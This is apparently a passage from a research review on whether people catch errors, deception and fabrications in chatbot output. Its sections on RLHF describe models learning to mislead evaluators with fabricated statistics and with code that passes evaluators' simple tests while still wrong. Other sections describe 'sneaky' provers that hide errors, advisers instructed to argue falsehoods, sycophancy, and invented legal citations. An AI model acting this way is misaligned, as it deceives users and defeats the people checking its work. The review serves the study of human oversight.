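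Danry and colleagues gave participants a short test of whether they resist an intuitive but wrong answer. Those who scored higher were not significantly less affected by the deceptive explanations. The researchers suggest that people may defer to a system presented as a fact-checker instead of thinking the question through.

Deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did, as the paper's title states, but this does not show that they were better arguments. Belief in the headlines moved by 0.68 points on average after a deceptive explanation and by 0.39 after an honest one. An honest explanation often agrees with what the reader already thinks, which leaves less room for the rating to move.

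### Errors planted in a model's reasoning

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues asked 800 American crowd workers directly whether a model's reasoning contained an error. Each worker saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, the model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

The researchers left some of the reasoning intact. In other cases they removed a step the verdict depended on, rewrote a step to contradict another, or added a detail found in neither the picture nor the description. They also varied whether the verdict matched the human annotators' label for the situation. The table shows how many readers reported an error.

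| Planted error | All readers | Verdict agreed with annotators | Verdict disagreed with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Omitted step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

Readers were fairly good at detecting contradictions (d′ of about 1.5) and invented details (about 1.4), but worse at detecting omitted steps (about 0.75). They can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by comparing it with the picture. An omitted step leaves nothing in the text to check, so readers have to work out what should have been there, as with the speed cameras. Omissions were also the most common fault that Park and colleagues found in unedited reasoning from six models.

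Some of the people who "missed" an omission may have made no mistake, since a reader who silently fills in a step too obvious to state has understood the argument correctly. Park and colleagues acknowledge this, and they chose steps that mattered to the verdict, which should have reduced the problem. Even so, 39% is probably an underestimate of how often people notice a gap that actually undermines an argument.

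Disagreeing with a verdict seems to have made participants more suspicious of the reasoning but no better at finding faults. In the last two columns, they reported every kind of error more often when the verdict disagreed with the annotators, whose view most participants presumably shared. But they also reported errors in intact reasoning far more often, 27% of the time compared with 4%. The d′ for omitted steps was about 1.25 when the verdict agreed with the annotators and 0.56 when it disagreed, and d′ was also lower under disagreement for the other two kinds of error.

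Each figure comes from only about 100 readers, so the apparent fall in discrimination is uncertain. The false alarms are partly understandable, because someone sure that a conclusion is wrong has some reason to think a step leading to it was wrong. Even so, readers were least likely to report a flaw when the conclusion was one most people would accept, which is a problem for anyone relying on them to catch invalid reasoning.

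Readers also reported errors less often when the model sounded more confident. They reported them in 50.4% of cases when the model hedged, 47.0% when its tone was neutral, and 40.5% when it used phrases such as "without doubt". Park and colleagues conclude that confident language makes people less likely to detect errors. However, these percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning was intact, since the average for the planted errors alone would be about 58%. Some of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms.

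Haste doesn't explain the missed errors. The median participant spent 6.8 minutes on one piece of reasoning and three questions, a much easier pace than in the conspiracy conversations. Detection rates stayed about the same when the researchers excluded fast responses.

Readers who missed a planted error rated their trust in the system at 3.12 on a seven-point scale, almost as high as the 3.23 from readers of intact reasoning. Readers who reported a planted error rated their trust at 1.99. Noticing the error may have lowered their trust, but people who already distrusted the system may also have been quicker to report errors.

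The experiment did not test whether length or layout makes errors harder to find, and there is little direct evidence on either. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine experienced users about how they look for mistakes in models' reasoning. Eight said they reviewed such reasoning sometimes or often, but a survey this small can't establish how much they catch. Experiments on training offer some indirect evidence, because training can change how a model presents its arguments as well as what it concludes.

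### Training a model to win approval

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and adjust the chatbot to score well. If the raters miss certain errors, the training can reward answers that contain them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF changed evaluators' mistakes. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an output came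 from before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' errors, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers barely improved, but evaluators approved of them more often. In the first reading experiment, the evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

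Training seems to have removed the faults that people find most easily. Before training, the reading model sometimes started by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its causal fallacies were subtler. Park's readers caught contradictions more often than other faults, so a model that learns to avoid contradictions can become more convincing without becoming more accurate.

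One question was about open-access journals, which don't charge readers. The model wrongly answered that redirecting funds to them would bring publishers more money. Before RLHF, it argued that publishers could spend "the money they would have made from subscriptions", even though they would no longer receive that money. After RLHF, it presented statistics on how much open access would add to the British, American and Australian economies. An evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct.

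Wen and colleagues classify those statistics as fabricated evidence, but the inference is also invalid. A benefit to a national economy does not necessarily go to publishers, so a reader could have rejected the argument without checking the figures. The statistics may have distracted readers from this flaw.

In the programming task, evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. They also had fewer separate functions and more complicated control flow, which made it harder to find the error by following the logic. Evaluators made more mistakes on these programs, even though they spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540).

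The result does not show that RLHF always makes people this much worse at checking. Wen and colleagues used small models, and three minutes is too short to read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. In the programming task, they designed the reward to imitate evaluators' habit of running a couple of simple tests, so the model was trained against much the same check the evaluators then used. When they rewarded correctness instead, the trained models misled people far less often.

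Later work also suggests that the effect depends on who supplies the reward. In the Old Bailey experiment by Wei and colleagues, where the juror was another model, training made the fabrications cruder. Training gives a model little reward for hiding errors that the judge would miss anyway.

### Correct solutions that are hard to check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. When they rewarded the model only for its final answer, it got more problems right, but its solutions became difficult for people to evaluate in limited time.

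The researchers then trained a smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They trained the larger model by rewarding it for solutions that the verifier rated as likely to be correct. To earn the reward, the solution had to be correct when the model was playing a "helpful" role and wrong when it was playing a "sneaky" one. The researchers alternated between training the two models, so each had to adapt to the other.

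Over successive rounds, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The helpful model also solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

Readers therefore can't assume that clear, well-organized reasoning is valid. Making solutions easier to follow helped people recognize correct ones, but during the same training, a model rewarded for deception learned to make its errors harder to find. The training also relied on problems with known answers, which researchers don't have for most questions people argue about.

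### Doctors given wrong suggestions

Expertise should help people notice invalid reasoning, because an expert is more likely to know what an argument has left out. Much of the clinical evidence is about overruling a wrong recommendation, which is a slightly different ability.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms. The researchers gave them made-up suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. To build confidence, the first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

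Radiologists at all three experience levels rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. The very experienced group was then more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced group, but still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly.

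The radiologists saw only a suggested category, without an argument for it, so the experiment measures how much experts defer, not how well they spot a bad inference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that showing clinicians the reasons for a recommendation does not consistently reduce this kind of deference and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. This fits the experiment by Danry and colleagues, in which explanations made wrong labels more persuasive.

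The same review describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy below what people achieved unaided. It also reports that juniors and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong outputs.

These less experienced doctors may also benefit most from a model. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that seeing a language model's suggested diagnoses for rare blood disorders improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not of specialists, and that the gains shrank markedly when the model's output was biased. So the doctors with the most reason to use a model may be the least able to tell when it has misled them.

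### Mathematicians checking model-written proofs

Mathematics offers a purer test, since a proof is supposed to contain every step needed to reach its conclusion and its readers are trained to check each one. But *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that everything after a false claim in the middle of a proof can still be locally valid. A reader who checks only that each later step follows from the one before won't notice that the proof fails.

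Mathematicians find many reasoning errors in models' answers when they grade carefully. For *IMProofBench* (2025), mathematicians wrote research-level problems and classified the mistakes in models' answers. Logical errors, such as unfounded assumptions and false implications, were the most common. They appeared in 40% of the answers from Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, while every other type appeared in well below 20%.

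These graders were unusually well placed to spot errors, because they had written the questions and knew the subject very well. We can't tell from their marks what share of the errors they caught, since nobody had planted errors and counted how many they missed. There is some indication that graders miss errors. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared experts' grades for 840 model-written solutions with those of an automatic grader, and suggested that the automatic grader might notice details that people overlooked, although it sometimes missed high-level logical errors.

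Strict rules can help graders catch omitted steps, which were the hardest errors for ordinary readers to notice. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) instructs judges to mark a solution as incorrect if it calls a step trivial when the reason isn't immediately obvious, and to assume that the model does not know how to derive that step. A mathematician might give a human colleague the benefit of the doubt and fill in the gap. The rule doesn't allow this for a model, so judges will also reject some proofs that the model could have completed.

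Checking this strictly takes time, and better models could make it less rewarding. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical system that writes 100 mathematics papers, 99 of them completely correct. A mathematician could spend every day verifying sound work and still miss the one flawed paper if its error was subtle. Suppose she has a 90% chance of suspecting the flawed paper and a 5% chance of wrongly suspecting each sound one. She would do very well by the standards of the other studies, but she would suspect about six papers on average and only about 15% of her suspicions would be right, so most of her follow-up work would go into sound papers.

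Mathematicians can have a computer do much of this work if they write the proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program then checks every inference, so an invalid step can't pass unless the program is faulty or the proof relies on an unproved assumption. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that this is usually a much smaller job, because the statement and its definitions tend to be far shorter than the proof.

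Translating a problem into Lean is still easy to get wrong. When models did this for a 2025 benchmark, an automatic check of meaning rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts then found further errors. In another case, Lean accepted a definition although the collection it described contained only the zero function. A proof about such a collection can be valid without establishing anything about the functions mathematicians wanted to study.

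## Whether people learn to distrust a model that is often wrong

A person who can't judge a model's individual claims might still learn from experience how far to trust the model. Similarly, people who can't assess a mechanic's diagnosis often judge the mechanic by whether the car ran afterwards.

### What learning from experience requires

A mechanic's customer soon finds out whether the work was good, has a fair idea that the mechanic was responsible for the result, and can go back to the same mechanic or avoid him. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people who consult a chatbot often can't tell soon whether an answer was good, or whether it was responsible for the result. They mostly ask about things they don't know. The results of financial or dietary advice arrive late and depend on many other things,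 and some historical and political questions never get a decisive answer.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 95% chance that a model is good, meaning it is right 90% of the time, and a 5% chance that it is bad, meaning it is right 20% of the time. A bad model is eight times as likely to make an error, so each error the user learns about should divide the odds that the model is good by eight. Those odds start at 19 to 1, so the user should be about 70% sure that the model is good after one error and about 23% sure after two.

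Without feedback, the user can judge the model only by his own doubts. If he doubts 30% of false answers and 10% of true ones, he will doubt 26% of the bad model's answers and 12% of the good model's. He would typically doubt one of four answers from the bad model, which should leave him about 94% sure that the model is good, almost as sure as he was at the start.

### Five conversations with the same adviser

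Jones and colleagues ran four experiments, registering their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and was allowed to state falsehoods.

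In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time, or never. In the feedback conditions, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer on that question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Participant's original answer to the fifth question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
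|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Low confidence, right or wrong | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | Low confidence, right or wrong | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | High confidence, right | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | High confidence, right | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (GPT-5) | Yes | High confidence, right or wrong | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The figures in Jones and colleagues' abstract, 67% against 21% with feedback and 38% against 48% without, come from Experiment 3. The fifth question in that experiment was the one each participant had been most confidently right about, so the adviser argued for a wrong answer whatever its record. The 67% is therefore how often an adviser that had been right four times persuaded people to abandon a correct answer they had held with about 95% confidence. The adviser's good record made its next error more persuasive. The radiologists who followed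 wrong suggestions about mammograms had also seen a run of correct ones first.

In Experiment 1, participants learned only some distrust of the adviser. They watched it get four questions wrong, and over those questions, where they felt sure of their own answers, the share who gave in when it disagreed fell from 56% to 35%. On the fifth question they were only about 21% confident in their own answers, and 61% took the adviser's. The researchers estimated that someone that unsure had about a 40% chance of switching without hearing any argument, so the adviser added roughly 20 points. Participants' distrust protected them less when they had no firm answer of their own.

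Jones and colleagues conclude that people start out with high trust in a model and then lose trust rather than gain it. Experiments 1 and 2 fit this, since participants without feedback followed the adviser about as often as participants who had seen it proved right. Experiment 3 fits less well, because an adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67% of people who had seen the record confirmed and 38% of those who had not. This suggests that seeing an adviser proved right can increase trust when people start out sure of their own answers.

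The participants in Experiments 1 to 3 were students at one American university and received no payment for correct answers. Conversations had a five-minute limit and lasted 1.2 minutes on average in Experiment 1. The rules also banned outside sources, so participants couldn't do the kind of check that exposed the fake cases in Mata. The results concern what people learn from talking to a model in a single session when they can't look anything up.

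### Learning without feedback

In Experiment 2, persuasion was so close to 100% in every group that a difference would have been hard to see. Persuasion was lower in Experiment 3, at 48% for the always-wrong adviser and 38% for the always-right one, but the difference is not statistically significant. With about 50 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way, so a good record could have increased persuasion a little, but by far less than the 46 points it added with feedback.

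The experiments' design partly explains this. The always-wrong adviser disagreed with two of a participant's correct answers and agreed with two incorrect ones. The always-right adviser also disagreed twice and agreed twice. Participants felt sure of all four answers, so without feedback they could tell the advisers apart only by the quality of their arguments. In subjects people know well, their confident beliefs are mostly right, so an adviser who often disagrees with them is probably unreliable. But on these questions, 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Jones and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people learned without feedback by trusting advisers who confidently agreed with them. The new experiments deliberately prevented this, so they may understate what people can learn in a familiar field.

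More troublingly, participants resisted some of the false claims without becoming warier of the adviser. Over the first four questions of Experiment 3's conversations without feedback, they gave up a confident answer 81% of the time when the adviser was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. Yet on the fifth question they were no warier of the adviser that had been wrong throughout. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. After Experiment 2, participants did estimate that the always-wrong adviser had made more errors than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but this did not show in how often they followed it.

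*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) found more sign of learning. The researchers paid people for correct answers on a quiz of ten two-option questions. Some participants chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random each time. The share of people who followed Claude to a wrong answer fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, or 14 points over the quiz. The share who followed it to a right answer did not fall significantly.

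Quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it were less compliant afterwards, 60.5% compared with 72.6%. Compliance did not drop among those who had resisted a human persuader, which suggests that the drop with Claude wasn't only because people who resist once are harder to persuade. Liu and colleagues infer that quiz takers learned to discount Claude's arguments. But they also found that Claude's messages were more repetitive than the humans', so quiz takers may instead have tired of its style. Liu and colleagues don't say in their main text whether quiz takers saw the right answers during the quiz, so it is unclear whether any learning happened without feedback.

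### What people infer from an explanation

Without feedback, users can judge a model only by how its answers sound. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much people can tell this way. Participants read a model's answer to a question, with its explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence (the probability it internally assigned to its answer), which participants never saw.

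Discrimination was measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored about 0.59 to 0.60, and the models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. Converted to d′ with the usual assumptions, these scores are 0.3 to 0.4 for the participants and about 1 for the models. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all old by now. Each had usable information about which of its answers were doubtful, but its explanations conveyed little of it.

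Participants also overestimated how often the models were right. That finding is weaker because the researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so someone used to a more accurate chatbot would naturally guess too high.

Longer explanations made participants more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a second set of experiments, the long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement of the answer and the model's confidence. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. Long explanations may therefore build trust that the model's accuracy doesn't justify.

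Wording that matched the model's own confidence, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", helped more. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy less and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues found this after the experiment by analysing only the ratings where the phrasing happened to match, so they did not test a system that phrased its answers this way. Participants' own answers did not become more accurate. They could tell that the model was unsure but didn't know enough to improve on its answer, like the students in Experiment 1 who had reason to doubt the adviser but no firm answer of their own.

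Participants who rated their own expertise highly were not significantly better at judging the model's answers in one study, and were no harder to persuade in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. People who said they enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion slightly more.

### Error or intent to mislead

After Experiment 1, participants used a seven-point scale to rate two possible explanations for any incorrect statements: that the adviser had made errors, and that somebody had instructed it to argue for an incorrect answer. For the always-wrong adviser, the average rating was 5.7 for errors and 5.9 for instructions. The second explanation was the true one, but participants suspected honest mistakes about as strongly. They could endorse both, so the ratings don't show which they would have picked if they could choose only one.

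Whether a model is mistaken or instructed to mislead affects what its user should do next. A model that makes honest mistakes about physics may still be reliable on grammar, so its user can avoid asking it about physics. A model instructed to mislead can be wrong wherever those instructions apply, including on subjects it would otherwise get right. The track record was some evidence of deception, because an adviser guessing at random would get all four two-option questions wrong only one time in 16. But the questions were tricky, and an honest adviser with common misconceptions could also have missed all four.

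### Human advisers

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using American adults recruited online. All participants received feedback. Over all five conversations, participants ended up with the model's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time, including conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the adviser and participant disagreed on the first question, the figures were 83% and 50%.

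A good record also helped the model much more than it helped human advisers. On the fifth question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right before and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This result mainly reflects the quality of the explanations, not greater trust in machines than in people. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 guessed that their adviser was an AI, but so did about half of those who talked to a person, and that guess made no significant difference to whether a human adviser persuaded them. The human advisers were other participants, randomly assigned a side to argue, and they often knew little about the question. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made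 false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Explanations like that may have cancelled the credit an adviser earned by being right, so a well-informed human adviser might have gained more from a good record.

### When the truth is easier to defend

A user without feedback could still be fairly safe if false claims were much harder to argue for than true ones. Jones and colleagues found that true claims had an advantage only in some circumstances. In Experiment 1, the adviser succeeded on the fifth question 76% of the time when arguing for true answers and 82% when arguing for false ones, not a significant difference. Across all four experiments, excluding conversations where the adviser's track record would confound the comparison, models succeeded 81% of the time for true answers and 71% for false ones.

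The researchers estimate that the advantage was about one percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their original answer and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. It grew because confidence made people who were right much harder to persuade. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the predicted chance of talking people out of a right answer fell from 82% to 60%, while the chance of talking them out of a wrong answer fell only from 83% to 77%. The small advantage among unsure people may explain why GPT-4o was about equally persuasive for and against conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, who had kept only participants who were unsure.

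The quiz that Liu and colleagues ran had a far larger apparent truth advantage, but much of it did not come from persuasion. Quiz takers followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one, but those figures include everyone who would have chosen Claude's answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with them, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones, so the truth had no advantage on this measure.

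That comparison is biased in the other direction, because only about 30% of the answers were initially wrong and could be corrected. Assuming Claude never pushed anyone away from the answer it was arguing for, it corrected about 41% of the wrong answers and changed about 22% of the right ones to wrong. These rates show a truth advantage, and they are the closest equivalent to the figures from Jones and colleagues, who counted only conversations in which the adviser disagreed with the participant. The 88.6% should equal the accuracy under truthful persuasion, which the paper gives as 82.4%. Its main text doesn't explain the mismatch, but using the higher figure would make the advantage larger.

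The two sets of questions probably explain much of the remaining difference. In the quiz, most people were right, presumably because many knew the answer, and knowledge helps people resist a false argument. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people got right about half the time, and balanced right and wrong answers within each participant's selection. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants also knew little about the deciding question. Liu and colleagues also paid for accuracy, which may have made their quiz takers more careful.

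Even where a truth advantage exists, it may arise because models argue better for the answer they would have given if asked neutrally, which was usually the true one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when defending positions that matched their prior beliefs, although arguments against those beliefs tended to get higher ratings for quality. The human advisers in Experiment 4 offer some evidence against this explanation. They were about as successful arguing for a true answer that they had first got wrong (57%) as for one they had got right (55%). If the explanation does hold for models, though, the truth advantage would not protect users on questions where the model's own answer is wrong.

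## When people challenge a model and when they check elsewhere

A user who doubts a model's claim can challenge it in the conversation, look it up somewhere else, or let it pass.

### How often users question a model

The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) counted how often people challenged Claude. It covered 9,830 conversations of several exchanges each, all from one week in January 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A Claude model recorded which of 11 user behaviours appeared in each conversation, including checking facts and asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

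Users questioned Claude's reasoning in about 16% of conversations, as calculated from two of Anthropic's comparisons. In 86% of conversations, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one, and they were 5.6 times as likely to question the reasoning in these conversations as in the rest. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* gives the difference as 14.7 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that users questioned the reasoning in about 18% of the conversations where they built on earlier replies and 3% of the others.

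Anthropic advises people to stay in the conversation and push back, but the comparison doesn't show that refining makes people more critical, because longer conversations also contain more replies to question. If users had a 3.2% chance of questioning each reply, their chance of questioning at least one of six would be about 18%.

In 12.3% of conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, program or interactive tool. In these conversations, users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the reasoning. The drop in questioning, from about 16% to 13%, has a margin of error of roughly two points, so it is probably real but modest.

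People may stop questioning work that looks finished. Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface, or that users may evaluate the result elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The index doesn't count checks made outside the chat. A programmer who asks Claude to explain a program would count as having questioned the model, but one who runs the program and watches it crash would not, even though running it is the better test.

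We also can't tell from these rates how often users object after noticing an error, because the index doesn't record whether Claude was wrong. Some users may have been questioning sound reasoning.

### Objecting to errors or to disagreement

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared users' objections with ratings of whether the model was right. It used conversations from April 2023 to July 2025 in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Huang selected replies in which the model clearly agreed or disagreed with a position the user had stated as their own, and a language model then labelled the user's next message. The message counted as pushback if the user doubted, disputed or rejected what the model said, insisted on their own position, or asked "Are you sure?"

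Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after the model disagreed with them and 8.2% after it agreed. The table splits these rates by whether the model's position was correct, according to a second set of model-generated labels. It also gives the rates for GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model that Huang told to play the user in the same conversations. The d′ values are calculated from these rates, with pushback counted as the sign of doubt.

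| Model's reply to the user's position | Real users: pushback if correct, if incorrect | Real users: d′ | Simulated users: pushback if correct, if incorrect | Simulated users: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 19.3%, 23.8% | 0.15 | 21.1%, 48.8% | 0.8 |
| Agreed | 7.2%, 12.2% | 0.30 | 16.2%, 58.1% | 1.2 |

Whether real users objected to a reply depended much more on whether it disagreed with them than on whether it was wrong. They objected more often to correct replies that disagreed with them than to incorrect replies that agreed with them. The rates imply that about 27% of the replies that disagreed with users were incorrect. About 31% of users' objections to such replies were to incorrect ones, little better than if they had objected at random.

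This is to be expected when the error is the user's own belief. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole as seen from outside, because crossing the edge takes forever while the hole evaporates in a finite time. The model agreed that an outside observer never sees the crossing. The user then restated the argument, whereas the simulated user objected that the infinite time was an artefact of the coordinate system. Someone who knew that would probably not have made the argument.

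The correctness labels are only moderately reliable. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 150 of the disagreements, it agreed with the original labels at 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By its labels, users pushed back on 13.8% of correct disagreements and 26.6% of incorrect ones, a d′ of about 0.46. The difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so users may barely distinguish correct disagreements from incorrect ones, or may do so considerably better than the table shows.

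Labelling mistakes also tend to make people look worse at telling incorrect disagreements from correct ones. If 30% of the disagreements labelled incorrect were really correct, and 10% of those labelled correct were really incorrect, the true gap in pushback between the two kinds would be 7.5 points, not 4.5. That is still smaller than the 12-point difference between disagreement and agreement. "Incorrect" also often meant that the model's objection or refusal was unwarranted, so the comparison doesn't cleanly test whether people object to invented facts.

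The overall level of pushback is uncertain too. Huang picked unusually explicit disagreements, and in a random sample of 50 disagreements only 8% to 10% of users pushed back. But the model that labelled pushback was conservative, and found only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate public dataset. The table also leaves out users who ended the conversation, some of whom may have left because they didn't believe the reply.

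The gap between real and simulated users matters because researchers use simulated users to test sycophancy, a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. When simulating users, GPT-6 Luna objected to incorrect replies two to five times as often as real users did. A test that relied on it would make errors look much more likely to be challenged than they are. Two Claude models came closer to real users in how they reacted to disagreement, but pushed back far more often overall. When Huang told Luna to use only knowledge the user had shown, it objected to incorrect disagreements almost as often as before (52.0%, down from 53.7%).

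### How experienced users say they check

In *How people check Claude's work* (2026), Anthropic asked people about checks that its logs don't record. An AI interviewer built on Claude questioned 129 unpaid volunteers who had registered for a course at Claude Academy, Anthropic's training programme, and 94 completed the interview. About two-thirds of those who answered the survey questions used AI daily, and a similar share had at least six months' experience.

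When describing recent work, 51% of participants mentioned checking Claude's output against something outside the conversation, such as source documents, official documentation, their own data or another person. About a tenth of those who checked combined several independent checks. Programmers mostly ran tests, while people doing research compared sources and sought second opinions.

Ten accounts described asking a second AI system. This is a weaker check than looking something up in a record, since the second system may make the same mistake.

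The 51% is the share of people who mentioned such a check, so it doesn't measure what share of Claude's claims they checked. Some of the others may have checked without mentioning it. But the participants had signed up to get better at using AI, so the general population probably checks less.

Of the 62 participants who named an obstacle, more cited lack of expertise in the subject than anything else, though the researchers had expected lack of time to be the main one. Some people without technical training said they couldn't tell good code from bad when Claude led them through building software. One participant watched gardening videos to learn enough to judge Claude's advice. Participants were also less confident about judging whether an answer was complete (3.5 out of 5) than about knowing when to verify one (3.9). Readers in Park and colleagues' experiment likewise had more trouble spotting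 omitted steps than any other fault.

Participants gave 18 accounts of errors they had missed, and half of these participants said the experience had changed how they worked. Some began asking Claude to quote its source before making a recommendation, and others began reviewing each stage of a long task instead of only the result. People tend to remember dramatic errors, so minor ones may be underrepresented.

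### Citations that few people open

Many chatbots attach links to their answers, which should make outside checking easy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded how often 12 undergraduates used them. The students asked nine systems questions and had to evaluate the accuracy of the answers, but nobody told them to look at the references. Hover and click rates for the references were below 25% on every system and highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% and 12% respectively. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5.

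Twelve students are too few to estimate how often people in general open citations. Wrong answers to some questions, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, also carried little risk. Still, these students had been asked to judge accuracy, and they seldom opened the sources that could have helped them.

People who look at references may still miss bad ones. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that participants spent longer on their first search task and clicked more when the answer came with references. But their trust did not depend significantly on whether that answer contained invalid links, and there was no evidence that they had noticed them.

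*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) examined whether people trust an answer more when it has randomly chosen citations than when it has none. When participants checked the random citations, their average trust rating was 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not statistically significant. So if irrelevant citations do increase trust, it seems they do so only when people don't check them. Participants who checked citations also trusted the answers less in general. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

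In *Catch Me if You Search*, the readers who did better with search results were shown the evidence, whereas readers given a link must first decide that a claim is worth checking.

### Who finds invented citations in court filings

In court, as in Mata, other people have a reason to look up what a lawyer cites. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of rulings about material that AI systems made up. It listed 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. By October 10 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. It grew by about five cases a day between those dates. In mid-November, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) put the total at more than 2,000.

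An entry normally means a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. The outcome may be a heavy penalty or only a warning. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries, and lawyers are involved in 587.

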